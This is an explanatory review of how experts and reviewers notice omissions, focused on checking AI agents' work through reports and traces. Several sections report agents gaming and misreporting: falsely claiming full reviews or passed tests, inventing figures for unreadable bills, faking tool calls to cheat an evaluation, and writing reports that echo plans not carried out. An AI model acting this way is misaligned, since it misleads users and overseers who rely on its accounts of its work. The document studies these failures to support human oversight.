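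People who arrive partway through an incident sometimes see at once what the people already there have missed, because they have not been explaining things away. Woods found evidence of this in 1984, when he analysed 99 simulated emergencies at nuclear power plants involving 23 experienced crews. The crews corrected about half of their own mistakes in carrying out actions but none of their mistaken diagnoses, which were noticed only when someone from outside the crew pointed them out.

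The experienced nurse who spotted the sepsis was a newcomer in this sense, since the trainee had already explained away the baby's falling temperature. But the nurse was also far more experienced than the trainee, so we can't tell from this case whether experience or being new made the difference. Being new also has a disadvantage. The nurse who realized that a premature baby was too limp in her mother's arms knew how that baby usually responded. A newcomer would have had no earlier explanations to abandon, but wouldn't have known what to expect from that baby.

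### Can experts trust the feeling that nothing is missing?

Not all expert intuitions are good, and experts can't easily tell which of their own to trust. In 2009 Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist who had spent his career studying errors of judgement, tried to work out when intuition deserves trust. They mostly agreed, although they had expected to disagree.

Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, start from Herbert Simon's definition of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory. For intuition to be reliable, the environment must contain valid cues, meaning regular links between what a person can observe and what is going on, and the person must have had an adequate opportunity to learn those links through practice and good feedback. A fire commander's intuition that a building is about to collapse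 deserves some trust, because such a building probably gives early signs and he has seen many buildings burn. A trader's intuition about the price of a particular share deserves little trust, however long he has been trading, because public information probably contains no signs that would predict that price.

The links need not be certain. Poker players can become skilled at spotting good bets even though many good bets lose. A professional's skill also varies across the tasks of the job. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. An auditor may be expert in judging figures such as accounts receivable but much weaker at recognizing signs of fraud. By the same reasoning, a radiologist could be excellent at finding nodules but no better than average at noticing that a bone is missing.

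Kahneman and Klein do not discuss absences when they set out these conditions, so the following is an inference from their argument. The first condition is often met. For example, a missing collarbone and a silent radio are both valid cues. But an absence can't start recognition in the way Simon describes, because there is nothing to recognize until the expert compares the situation with an expectation.

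The second condition is harder to meet, because people often never discover the omissions they overlook. Suppose 20 reports with an omission cross a reviewer's desk in a year, and she catches 12 of them, or 60%. If all eight of the others later cause trouble and come back to her, she can work out her true rate. If only two come back, she knows of 14 omissions and has caught 12, so she seems to have a success rate of 86%. If she catches a share *c* of omissions and a share *f* of the ones she misses later comes to light, the rate she sees is

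*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *f*).

As *f* approaches zero, this approaches 100% for any reviewer who catches anything. Poor and excellent reviewers would then have the same reason to rate themselves highly, and neither would learn which omissions they tend to miss.

The reviewer finds out about nearly all of her false alarms but few of her misses. If she complains that a report lacks a risk assessment, its author will soon tell her that it is on page nine. She may therefore learn from experience to raise fewer alarms, and could become worse at noticing omissions while feeling that her judgement has improved. This would be a milder form of what Robin Hogarth called a "wicked environment", in which people learn the wrong lesson from experience. Kahneman and Klein give the example of an early twentieth-century physician who had a feeling for which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked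 by examining their tongues, without washing his hands in between, and so gave them the disease he had predicted.

Feedback can take years to arrive. In one case that Hults and colleagues collected, 15 centimetres of an epidural catheter, a thin tube for delivering drugs near the spine, stayed inside a patient after a procedure. Nobody noticed for 12 years, although the patient had X-rays and CT scans on which doctors could have found it. Whoever removed the rest of the catheter could have kept removing catheters all that time without learning of the mistake.

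Experts get good feedback on some absences. At fire after fire, the plastics-factory commander could have watched for white smoke and seen within a minute or so whether it appeared. An expert who watches a process in which a sign is due at a known time gets the practice that Kahneman and Klein require, but a person who checks finished work for missing content often does not.

An expert's confidence is a poor substitute for such practice. Kahneman and Klein write that people cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it is correct, and that confidence often depends on how well the information fits together rather than on its quality. Kahneman once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no value, yet he remained just as convinced that he understood each candidate. Confidence is a particular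 problem with omissions, though this is again an inference. A missing paragraph doesn't contradict anything else on the page, as a wrong figure may, and a report that leaves out an awkward result may fit together better than one that includes it.

### When expertise should help and when it should hurt

The evidence that experience doesn't help people notice what is missing is stronger than the evidence that it makes them worse at it. In most of the medical studies, experienced people missed about as much as their juniors. The evidence for mechanisms that could put experts at a disadvantage comes from experiments on ordinary readers and learners, or from incidents with no comparison group.

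| Condition | Expected effect of expertise on noticing an absence | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A specific sign is due at a known time or place, and the expert is watching for it | Helps | Interview accounts such as the plastics-factory fire |
| The task or the expert's training directs attention to the place where something is missing | Helps | Measured for one absence (the clavicle, with the cancer instruction); otherwise for things that were present, such as brain lesions and the gun |
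| The expert has practised the same kind of check and learned about the misses | Helps | Kahneman and Klein's conditions; the application to absences is inferred |
| The task directs attention elsewhere | Little or no help | Measured for things that were present, such as the breast mass; inferred for absences |
| The expert is reading an account of a familiar routine that runs smoothly without the missing step | May hurt | Measured in ordinary readers by Bower, Black and Turner; inferred for experts |
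| The expert has already settled on an explanation and can excuse the absence as late or recorded elsewhere | May hurt | Woods's simulated emergencies for mistaken diagnoses in general; inferred for absences |
| Missed omissions rarely come to light, while false alarms do | May hurt | Inferred; none of these studies tested it |

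## What changes when the work was done by an AI agent?

The commander at the plastics factory was looking at the smoke when he noticed that it had not turned white. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work is more like a person reading about the fire the next day. She has the agent's report, the finished result, and perhaps a trace (a record of the agent's actions). She may never have looked at the material the agent worked on.

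### What the reviewer has to go on

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of an agent's work its report covers. They used SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents, and compared each agent's final message with the log of its actions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions, though any report has to be shorter than the log. This share differed by only 1.6 percentage points between sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code and sessions where the developer didn't, so a report that mentions few of the agent's actions isn't much of a warning to a reviewer.

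The absence of a check from an agent's report may therefore be only weak evidence that the agent skipped it. Suppose an agent mentions 80% of the checks it runs and never claims one it skipped. A report that omits a particular check is then five times as likely if the agent skipped the check as if it ran it. If the agent mentioned only 9.4% of its checks, the rate at which the SWE-chat agents mentioned an average action, the omission would be only 1.1 times as likely. Now suppose the agent mentions 80% of the checks it runs but also claims to have run half of those it skips. An omission is then 2.5 times as likely if the agent skipped the check, and a claim to have run it is only 1.6 times as likely if the agent did run it. Apart from the 9.4%, these rates are invented, but they show that false claims weaken the evidence from both omissions and claims.

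The reviewer also arrives after the work is over. The fire commander expected white smoke within a minute, and so knew when it was late. The reviewer of a finished report has no such deadline to remind her, so she has to think of what should be there herself. But she is usually not in an emergency, and if she has a trace, she can go back to any moment of the work, which no fire commander can do.

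The reviewer's sources are also less independent than those of the naval commander who doubted the Exocet report. He could listen to several ships, whereas she gets both the result and the account of it from one agent. The trace is better evidence than the report because the software around the agent records it, but even a trace is not always reliable. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, of an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents expected a scorer to inspect their traces, and at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. Those agents were trying to cheat an evaluation, so the figure is weak evidence about ordinary office work.

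A reviewer can know the subject well and still expect the wrong things of an agent. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) recorded 48 human workers and four agent set-ups on 16 tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. Humans and agents shared 83% of their broad steps, nearly always in the same order, but their detailed steps were very different. The agents wrote programs for almost everything, including design. Their detailed steps matched 34.9% of the time with people who also used programs, but only 7.1% with people who did not.

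A reviewer can't take for granted that an agent noticed what a person doing the same work would have noticed. A bookkeeper who types figures from bills into a spreadsheet looks at every bill, so she can't help noticing one that is illegible. When an agent does the typing, she may assume it noticed too, but a program can easily pass over a bill it can't read. Klein and colleagues describe a similar problem with instruments. A novice may trust every reading, then run into difficulties and decide never to trust the system again, whereas a skilled operator knows when the readings are likely to mislead. Learning this takes practice and feedback, and what a reviewer learns from one model may not apply to the next.

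An agent's report can also encourage a reviewer to fill in missing steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared agents' reports with the plans the agents had stated beforehand. On average, the agents abandoned 27.7% of their planned steps. When an agent kept to its plan, its report tended to match what it had done, but the further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than its actions (a rank correlation of 0.55). The measure is coarse, since it sorts everything into six types of action and most reports contain few claims. It also doesn't show that the reports were false. But if this pattern also holds for individual steps, a report may look most like the expected routine when the agent has left parts of it out.

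### Four gaps in one piece of work

Suppose a water company gives an agent 1,200 meter readings that clerks typed from paper forms, along with scans of the forms. The company asks the agent to clean the data, compare every reading above 500 cubic metres with its scan, correct any typing errors, and report what it did, including a list of the readings it compared. Fourteen readings are above 500 cubic metres. The work could fall short in four ways.

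| What is missing | Expectancy that would expose it | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|---|
| The agent compares the readings but leaves the list out of its report | The report contains everything the company asked for | The instructions and the report |
| The agent never opens the scans, and the cleaned data look normal | The agent opens 14 scans; some high readings turn out to be real | The trace, the cleaned data and the scans |
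| The agent never opens the scans but claims that it compared them all | A comparison leaves a record of 14 opened files | The trace and the scans |
| The report mentions no illegible forms, excluded rows, failed attempts or open questions | Work of this kind usually leaves some loose ends | The report and working files for a hint, and the trace or scans for confirmation |

A reviewer can notice that the list is missing by comparing the report with the instructions, even if she knows nothing about water meters or agents.

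If the agent skips the comparison, the reviewer needs more knowledge. For example, the agent might assume that all 14 high readings have a misplaced decimal point, divide each by ten, and list the 14 corrections. A hurried reader could mistake this for the list the company wanted. A reviewer who understands agents could check the trace and see that the agent never opened the scans. Someone who understands water systems could notice the problem from the cleaned data alone, because pipes leak and some high readings should be real. Knowing this is the closest equivalent in this example to a nurse's knowledge of how a healthy baby behaves.

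If the agent skips comparing the readings and then falsely claims to have compared them, it adds a commission error to the omission and makes the gap harder to find. The report now contains everything the instructions would lead the reviewer to expect, so nothing in it prompts her to open the trace. Her knowledge of leaking pipes would still help, unless the agent had also left a few high readings unchanged.

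Missing by-products are weaker evidence, though they become stronger as the amount of work grows. If one form in ten is illegible, the chance that all 14 are legible is 0.9¹⁴, or about 23%. Suppose an agent that never looked at the forms always writes a tidy report, meaning one that mentions no illegible forms. A tidy report is then about 4.4 times as likely from that agent as from one that looked. With 50 forms, the ratio would be about 194. These ratios hold only if an agent that looked would mention every illegible form. If it mentions only half of them, the ratios fall to about 2 and 13.

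A reviewer also can't tell from a suspiciously tidy report what went wrong. The agent may have skipped the comparison, or it may have made it, found three forms it couldn't read, and left them out of the report.

### How agents skip and misreport steps

Agents do all of these things, including when nobody has made the task impossible. Smyth and colleagues asked agents based on 12 models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had scoped the review. Each set was small enough for the model to read in full. They then used the traces to check which files each agent had read, counting a file as read if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

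| | Read something from every file | Admitted the gap | Left the gap unmentioned | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All 12 models | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

When agents had left files unread, they hid or denied the gap in four out of five reports. The models also misled in different ways. A reviewer of Grok-4.6's work would mostly need to notice that the report did not mention coverage, while a reviewer of Claude Opus 5's work would need to doubt a plain statement that every file had been read. Experience reviewing one model's work could therefore prepare someone badly for reviewing the other's.

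The wording gave little indication of how much an agent had read. Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had read something from every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 77%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

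These rates come from only five scenarios. Smyth and colleagues designed them to require thorough reading, partly because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying the rates to all work by agents.

Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined ordinary work instead. They checked 435 reports from SWE-chat against the session records and found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. Separately, they classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, while only 13 (4%) misreported which actions the agent had taken, or when.

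In one typical case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." It had done all of these things, but it had uploaded the work to the wrong repository, so the proposed change that the user was waiting for had not been updated.

The 4% may well understate how often agents claim steps they never took, because users challenge what they run into. A fix that doesn't work soon causes an error, but a check that never ran causes none if the result happens to be right. Complaints in general have this limitation. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which collects users' accounts of failed delegation, counts 679 cases in which agents misrepresented the actions they had performed, but it can't include cases that users never discovered. One user found out only later that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, despite reporting that it had.

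By reading the logs, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that some agents had claimed work they hadn't done. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but it had only searched the test files for text without running them. Another reported sending its changes to a shared server, but the log contained no such action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't estimate how common this is, because the language model that judged most of the claims agreed poorly with their own hand coding and was too lenient towards the agents. Their sessions also come from the same collection as those of Yang and colleagues, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other.

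*AgentSWE* (2026) tested coding agents on building and improving other agents. In several reports, the coding agents vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, reported that its final program produced the required output for both development cases, but the delivered file differed from every version it had run. A reviewer who looked for a test in the trace would have found only a test of an earlier version.

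*Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes between a research agent reporting a number it never produced and reporting a real number for the wrong experiment, metric or run. Yang and colleagues describe a case of the second error, in which an agent announced that its fix was "deployed and healthy" when the healthy result belonged to an older version. In the meter example, the agent might open 14 scans from the wrong month. A reviewer who only counted the opened files would miss this, so she also needs an expectancy about which files the agent should open.

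Wang and colleagues' comparison includes an example very close to the meter readings. An agent had to extract data from images of bills, which was easy for the human workers. It couldn't read the images, so it made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet, without mentioning this even in its recorded reasoning. Another agent had trouble extracting figures from company reports the user had supplied, so it looked for such reports on the web instead. Wang and colleagues write that agents rarely stated such departures from the task. When the researchers summarised the trace of an agent that had invented five entries, the summary only repeated the instruction to extract data from the receipts. To find the invention, a reviewer would have had to read the agent's program and notice that the numbers were already written in it.

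Across the 16 tasks, the agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the human workers', but the agents took 88.3% less time on tasks that both completed. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so its success rates are out of date. The 2026 studies show that newer models still misreport.

There is less evidence about missing by-products. In *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to improve an agent over several rounds. Its final report omitted four regressions (results that had become worse) that the model had recorded for the delivered version. The model also reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although it had recorded scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. A reader who wondered why every reported change was an improvement could have found the failures in the trace.

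Reviewers can put more trust in an agent's account of what it didn't do than in its claim to have finished. *AgentSWE* identified nine unsupported reports from agents that built or improved other agents, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record.

### What the developers report

AI developers acknowledge the problem in their system cards, the documents they publish about a model's behaviour and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, and warns in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on claims from subagents, the helper agents it delegates to, without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" in its GPT-5.6 card among the misaligned behaviours it found in coding work.

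The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, summarises Anthropic's card for that model as showing a considerable improvement in honesty, especially when it works as an agent. In the file-review experiment, the later Claude Opus 5 had the lowest rate of misleading reports after incomplete reviews, but that rate was still 59%.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for appearing to finish their work. If a grader can't tell finished work from a convincing claim to have finished, a report that admits a gap may score worse than one that hides it. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for false claims by its model o3, and tried to correct them by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Its later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports after 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The experiment did not test whether training caused this. If training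 did cause it, a report that looks complete would be poor evidence that the work is complete, because agents would have learned to write such reports whether or not they had done the work.

### Receiving an assessment instead of building one

Even an honest report might make a reviewer less likely to notice trouble. In *Problem detection*, Klein and colleagues hypothesized that people notice early trouble more slowly when a computer gives them an assessment than when they build their own. They left this for future research to test and did not explain why it would happen, but the data-frame account suggests a reason. An employee who compares meter readings with scans learns how messy the forms are and what a real leak looks like. A manager who receives only the conclusion gets a frame without most of the expectancies that could make her doubt it.

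Klein and colleagues connected the hypothesis to two experiments from the 1990s. Layton and colleagues (1994) studied a flight-planning computer system and found that when it generated solutions for people to review, they missed flaws in its recommendation. Guerlain and colleagues (1999) instead had people work through the problem themselves while the computer reminded them of things and criticised their process. This helped them handle cases that were difficult for either the people or the machine alone.

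The same paper describes a third experiment, in which Olson and Sarter (2001) put airline pilots in simulated flights. An automated system made recommendations that the pilots had to accept or reject, and some of these conflicted with safe operation. The pilots were experts in flying, but they often missed the conflicts because they couldn't anticipate how a recommendation would affect the aircraft's later configuration.

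The experiments are consistent with the hypothesis but don't quite test it. As Klein and colleagues describe them, they were about whether people caught flaws, while the hypothesis is about how soon people become concerned. The computers also gave advice before people made their decisions, whereas an agent may have finished the whole task before anyone reads its report. A reviewer who is slow to become concerned may therefore have already accepted the work.

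*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of combining human and AI judgements. In one, the AI recommended a decision and a person accepted or rejected it. In the other, the person and the AI judged the case independently, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. The independent method was more accurate in all the datasets. Berger and colleagues attribute this to people's difficulty in telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice. The result supports forming a judgement before seeing the AI's, but the study measured the accuracy of decisions, not how quickly anyone noticed trouble. Some of the gain may also come from adding the second person.

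Wang and colleagues found that people who used AI tools for single steps kept much the same workflow and worked 24.3% faster than people who worked without AI. People who relied on AI for the entire task moved from building to reviewing and debugging, and were 17.7% slower. The study's percentages imply that only about three of the 48 workers did this, and Wang and colleagues note that such workers tended to have less expertise in the task. The slowdown doesn't show whether they missed more problems or spent longer looking for them.

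One reason to expect the opposite of the hypothesis is that a reviewer who did none of the agent's work comes to it fresh, like the outsiders who noticed the crews' mistaken diagnoses in Woods's simulated nuclear emergencies. But if she reads the agent's report first, she starts with the agent's explanation of the evidence and may have no reason to question it until she looks at the scans or the trace.

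## How often do reviewers catch omissions and skipped steps in AI work?

Reviewers miss a large share of the faults in AI work, both in single drafts and in work done by agents. In four studies of doctors, programmers and technology workers, they caught on average between about a third and two thirds of the faults the researchers counted. Only one of the studies counted omissions alone, so the results are better evidence of how often people miss errors of any kind than of whether omissions are especially hard to notice.

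### Doctors reviewing AI drafts

In a study published in *npj Digital Medicine*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care physicians to review and edit AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. Two second-hand accounts, Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* and PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, report that at least 13 physicians missed each error and only one corrected all four.

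| Error in the draft | Omission or commission error |
|---|---|
| A typing error in the name of a drug | Commission error |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Commission error |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Omission |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, dismissed as a stomach bug | Both |

Some physicians edited a faulty draft but left the error in. According to Medical Economics, seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 13 missed each error, at least four must have edited each draft without correcting the error.

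The child had textbook signs of ketoacidosis, but the draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, and only five of the 20 physicians flagged this. The others may have accepted the stomach virus as the explanation. Without diabetes in mind, they would not have expected the reply to call for urgent care, so it would have seemed complete. This is an inference, because the study recorded what the physicians changed and not what they expected. Biro and colleagues similarly suggest that a plausible answer from the AI can stop a doctor from considering other diagnoses. They also suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts had nothing wrong with them.

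Neither account mentions a group that answered the same messages without drafts, so we can't tell from this study how many physicians would have missed the signs anyway. But the physicians didn't realize how much they were missing. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, measured only the detection of omissions. The CARE tool marks sentences in a medical source text that seem important but don't appear in an AI-written summary. In a preliminary study of 75 reviews, clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without these marks. With the marks, they found only 60.3% themselves, although the reviews took no longer. The paper also reports 79.0% assisted coverage, which presumably includes omissions that the tool marked but the clinicians did not find themselves.

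The 50.4% depends on who decides what a summary should contain. Bedi and colleagues count a source sentence as an omission if it belongs in a good summary and the summary doesn't cover it. They had the AI model GPT-5 make these judgements, guided by a human-written summary, and compared them with those of two clinicians on 46 documents. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which is 1 when two lists of omissions are identical. The two clinicians scored 0.85 against each other on hospital records and 0.72 on conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-5 scored 0.80 and 0.66 against the clinicians.

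If two lists are equally long, an F1 of 0.72 means 28% of the items on each list are missing from the other. A clinician could find everything she considered important and still score well below 100% against a colleague's list. Some of the omissions that clinicians "missed" may have been sentences they saw and thought unimportant.

The standard can also be very demanding. In the hospital records that Bedi and colleagues used to test the tool, the source text averaged 115 sentences, and 48.6% of these counted as omissions, or about 56 per summary. The 50.4% can't be compared directly with the physicians' results, because finding half of such a long list is a different task from noticing that a short message leaves out the advice to take a sick child to hospital.

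### Programmers and silent defects

Reviewers can often do more than read an agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) let 36 people inspect, run and change code that an agent had written for them. Each person used the agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious defect that made an automatic check fail in two others, and had a "silent defect" that passed the check in the remaining two.

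Participants had to pass the check before submitting their work, but the instructions warned them that it covered only basic functions. They could reopen the list of requirements, read the code, try their own inputs and question the agent. They found and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result.

Dissanayake and colleagues don't separate omissions from commission errors. The last column of this table is therefore an interpretation.

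| What the code did | Fixed by | What was missing or wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Merged back-to-back classes as if they overlapped | 1 of 12 | A wrong rule |
| Dropped people from a class list if they had already attended another class | 3 of 12 | A wrong rule that left names out of the result |
| Kept a machine's first reading instead of its latest | 4 of 12 | A wrong rule |
| Kept the first request listed for each person on a waiting list instead of the earliest one | 5 of 11 | A wrong rule |
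| Merged tags that differed only in capital letters, then separated them again | 6 of 12 | A wrong rule in the last step |
| Ignored refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 | A missing operation |

The two defects closest to omissions are the ignored refunds, which three quarters of participants fixed, and the dropped names, which only a quarter fixed. Perhaps the refunds were easier because people know from everyday life that a refund should reduce a bill, but the study did not test this.

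More usefully, Dissanayake and colleagues also examined where the reviews went wrong. They used participants' messages to the agent, the code they ran and other recorded actions to trace what happened in each of the 71 cases.

| How far the review got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required check | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, without finding the defect | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not one related to the defect | 5 |
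| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 29 of the 43 failures, the participant never tested a specific way in which the code might be wrong. A generic check might mean rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent to "check" its work, and neither would necessarily reveal the ignored refunds. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal them, because the balance should be zero, but the person must already expect zero to see that the result is wrong.

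One participant found the defect in the tags by noticing a missing test, and recalled that "The supplied example did not test case-insensitive behavior." The participant then tried tags that differed only in capitalization, and the code failed. The missing test was an absent cue, which the participant had reason to expect from the list of requirements. Other participants could have consulted the same list, but many accepted the passing check as sufficient.

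Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had fixed a defect. In 34 of the 43 failures they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, and on average they were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the defect. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. The sixteen people who fixed one silent defect but not the other rated themselves, on average, almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. A person's sense of having checked more carefully than usual may therefore be some evidence that they fixed the problem, even if a general feeling that the work is correct is not.

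Participants also averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks in which they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on the others. Repairing a defect takes time, so this doesn't prove that slower reviewing works better. But they spent 62% of their time on the successful tasks without typing, compared with 43% on the others, which could mean they were stopping to read or think.

Seeing an obvious failure may briefly make reviewers more watchful. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came immediately after a task with an obvious one, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive.

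Feedback may have helped for longer. After three tasks, participants saw the results of their work, including defects they had missed. They fixed 28% of silent defects before seeing the results and 51% afterwards. They were no more likely to make extra checks in the second half, but they were better at recognizing defects. Kahneman and Klein's account of intuition would roughly predict this, since people rarely learn about their misses in ordinary reviewing. However, the participants had also had more practice by then, and one said the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions.

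### Reviewing an agent's trace

A programmer can test code against a requirement, but someone reviewing an agent's web search may have to work out from the trace whether the agent looked in the right places. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on this problem with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its steps as text and screenshots. Each experiment had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company, and eight people took part in both of the first two.

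In the first experiment, participants ran three tasks at the same time. In one, the agent had to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. For six participants, it couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it instead. Three of the six noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. The agent in Wang and colleagues' study also supplied numbers when it couldn't complete a required step, inventing figures for bills it couldn't read.

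The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents paid a different price. Only two participants noticed this. Magentic-UI prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

Another task was to find all the tuna appetizers on a recipe website. In most of the incorrect results, the agent had not scrolled down to a section of appetizers, although the section's heading was visible on the screen. One participant noticed that the agent had returned five of six recipes and decided that five was probably good enough. So when an omission remains after a review, the reviewer may have noticed it and accepted it.

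Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that many participants focused on the final answer instead of the trace, or opened the trace only if something in the answer seemed wrong. This can work for catching an unlikely price, but it works less well for a missing recipe, because a list of five recipes may look as complete as a list of six.

In the second experiment, participants judged answers that the agent had already produced. They saw each answer with one of three summaries of the agent's work: a flowchart of its steps, a text with links to the evidence, or a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. They could also consult the original trace. They correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the list. The differences may have come from the tasks, since each type of summary was tested on a different set of tasks, with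 only two wrong answers per set.

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable, and one thought they might have followed a similar process. Another participant caught an error by comparing the process with what the task required. The agent was supposed to use reviews by people with children, but it had never checked whether a reviewer had a child.

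All of them compared the agent's work with a procedure they expected, but some expected a more detailed procedure than others. Detail matters because, as Wang and colleagues found, agents usually follow the same broad steps as people. If a reviewer expects only that an agent will search for hikes, read reviews and choose one, nearly any agent will meet that expectation. A reviewer who expects the agent to check the family of each person who wrote a hike review is much more likely to notice a skipped step.

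The third experiment compared the ordinary trace with a redesigned display that combined the requirements and assumptions with highlighted evidence and links to the relevant steps. Each of the 12 new participants judged two correct and two wrong answers with each display. Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the new display.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
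| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |

(The counts follow from the averages and percentages in the paper.) The new display helped people reject wrong answers a little faster, but not more often. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false alarms. People who accepted wrong answers were also more confident with the new display, which is a serious drawback in a review tool.

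These counts also show that a reviewer's approval can be weak evidence that an answer is correct. With the ordinary trace, participants accepted 22 of 24 correct answers and 11 of 24 wrong ones, so they were only twice as likely to accept a correct answer as a wrong one. If an agent gave 100 answers and 20 were wrong, reviewers would accept about 73 correct answers and 9 wrong ones at these rates. The share of wrong answers would fall from 20% before review to 11% among the accepted answers. A reviewer's lack of objection is therefore some evidence that the work is sound, but much weaker evidence than the silence of four ships was against a missile.

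Participants in this experiment often checked things they could settle easily, such as a calculation or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. Every participant said of at least one task that the agent had not been thorough enough. One said they more or less trusted that the agent had searched completely, and added, "I can only check like certain facts if they're right or wrong." A reviewer can compare a stated price with a screenshot, but the screenshots don't show a better source that the agent never opened.

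### Do people miss omissions more often than other errors?

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) argues that human reviewers don't miss omissions more often than commission errors, although the feature-positive effect suggests they should. Its evidence about people comes from a study by Biro and colleagues, in which physicians caught about a quarter to a third of each kind of error. The paper is mainly about AI models that check clinical notes. These models were much worse at detecting omissions than added or altered content.

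Four errors are far too few to establish this. Even if they were typical, 20 physicians reviewing two errors of each kind give only 40 reviews per kind, so chance could easily hide a difference of 20 percentage points. The comparison also may not separate the two kinds. The reply about the sick child lacked a warning but also gave the wrong explanation, so a physician could have caught it by noticing either problem.

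Errors of the same kind also vary too much in difficulty for a few of each to give a reliable comparison. In the programming study, participants fixed 4 of 24 cases (17%) of the two hardest defects and 15 of 24 (63%) of the two easiest. A study that happened to use two hard omissions and two easy commission errors could find a large difference due only to the difficulty of those errors, and a different selection could hide a real difference between omissions and commission errors.

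Fox and colleagues acknowledge that the human comparison is "indicative only", because it involved a different task and different material from their own. The paper comes from Composo, a company whose own AI judge was among those tested. This is a reason to read the results about AI judges carefully, but it has little bearing on the claim about people.

Other writers expect the opposite. *For the record*, a narrative review of systems that draft clinical notes from speech, concludes from simulation studies that omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the reader has to recognize what is absent. It also reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%, so reviewers can be very effective in some conditions. But these figures don't separate missing words from wrong ones, and the review doesn't back its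 claim about omissions with a figure for how often reviewers miss them.

What reviewers are used to reading also matters. Fox and colleagues had AI models compare 98 clinical notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. According to the models, every note had at least one material discrepancy. In the larger collection, 56% of all discrepancies were missing facts. No clinician confirmed these counts, and a good note can leave things out. Still, a doctor used to short notes may not expect an AI-drafted note to include every fact, and so may see nothing wrong when one is missing.

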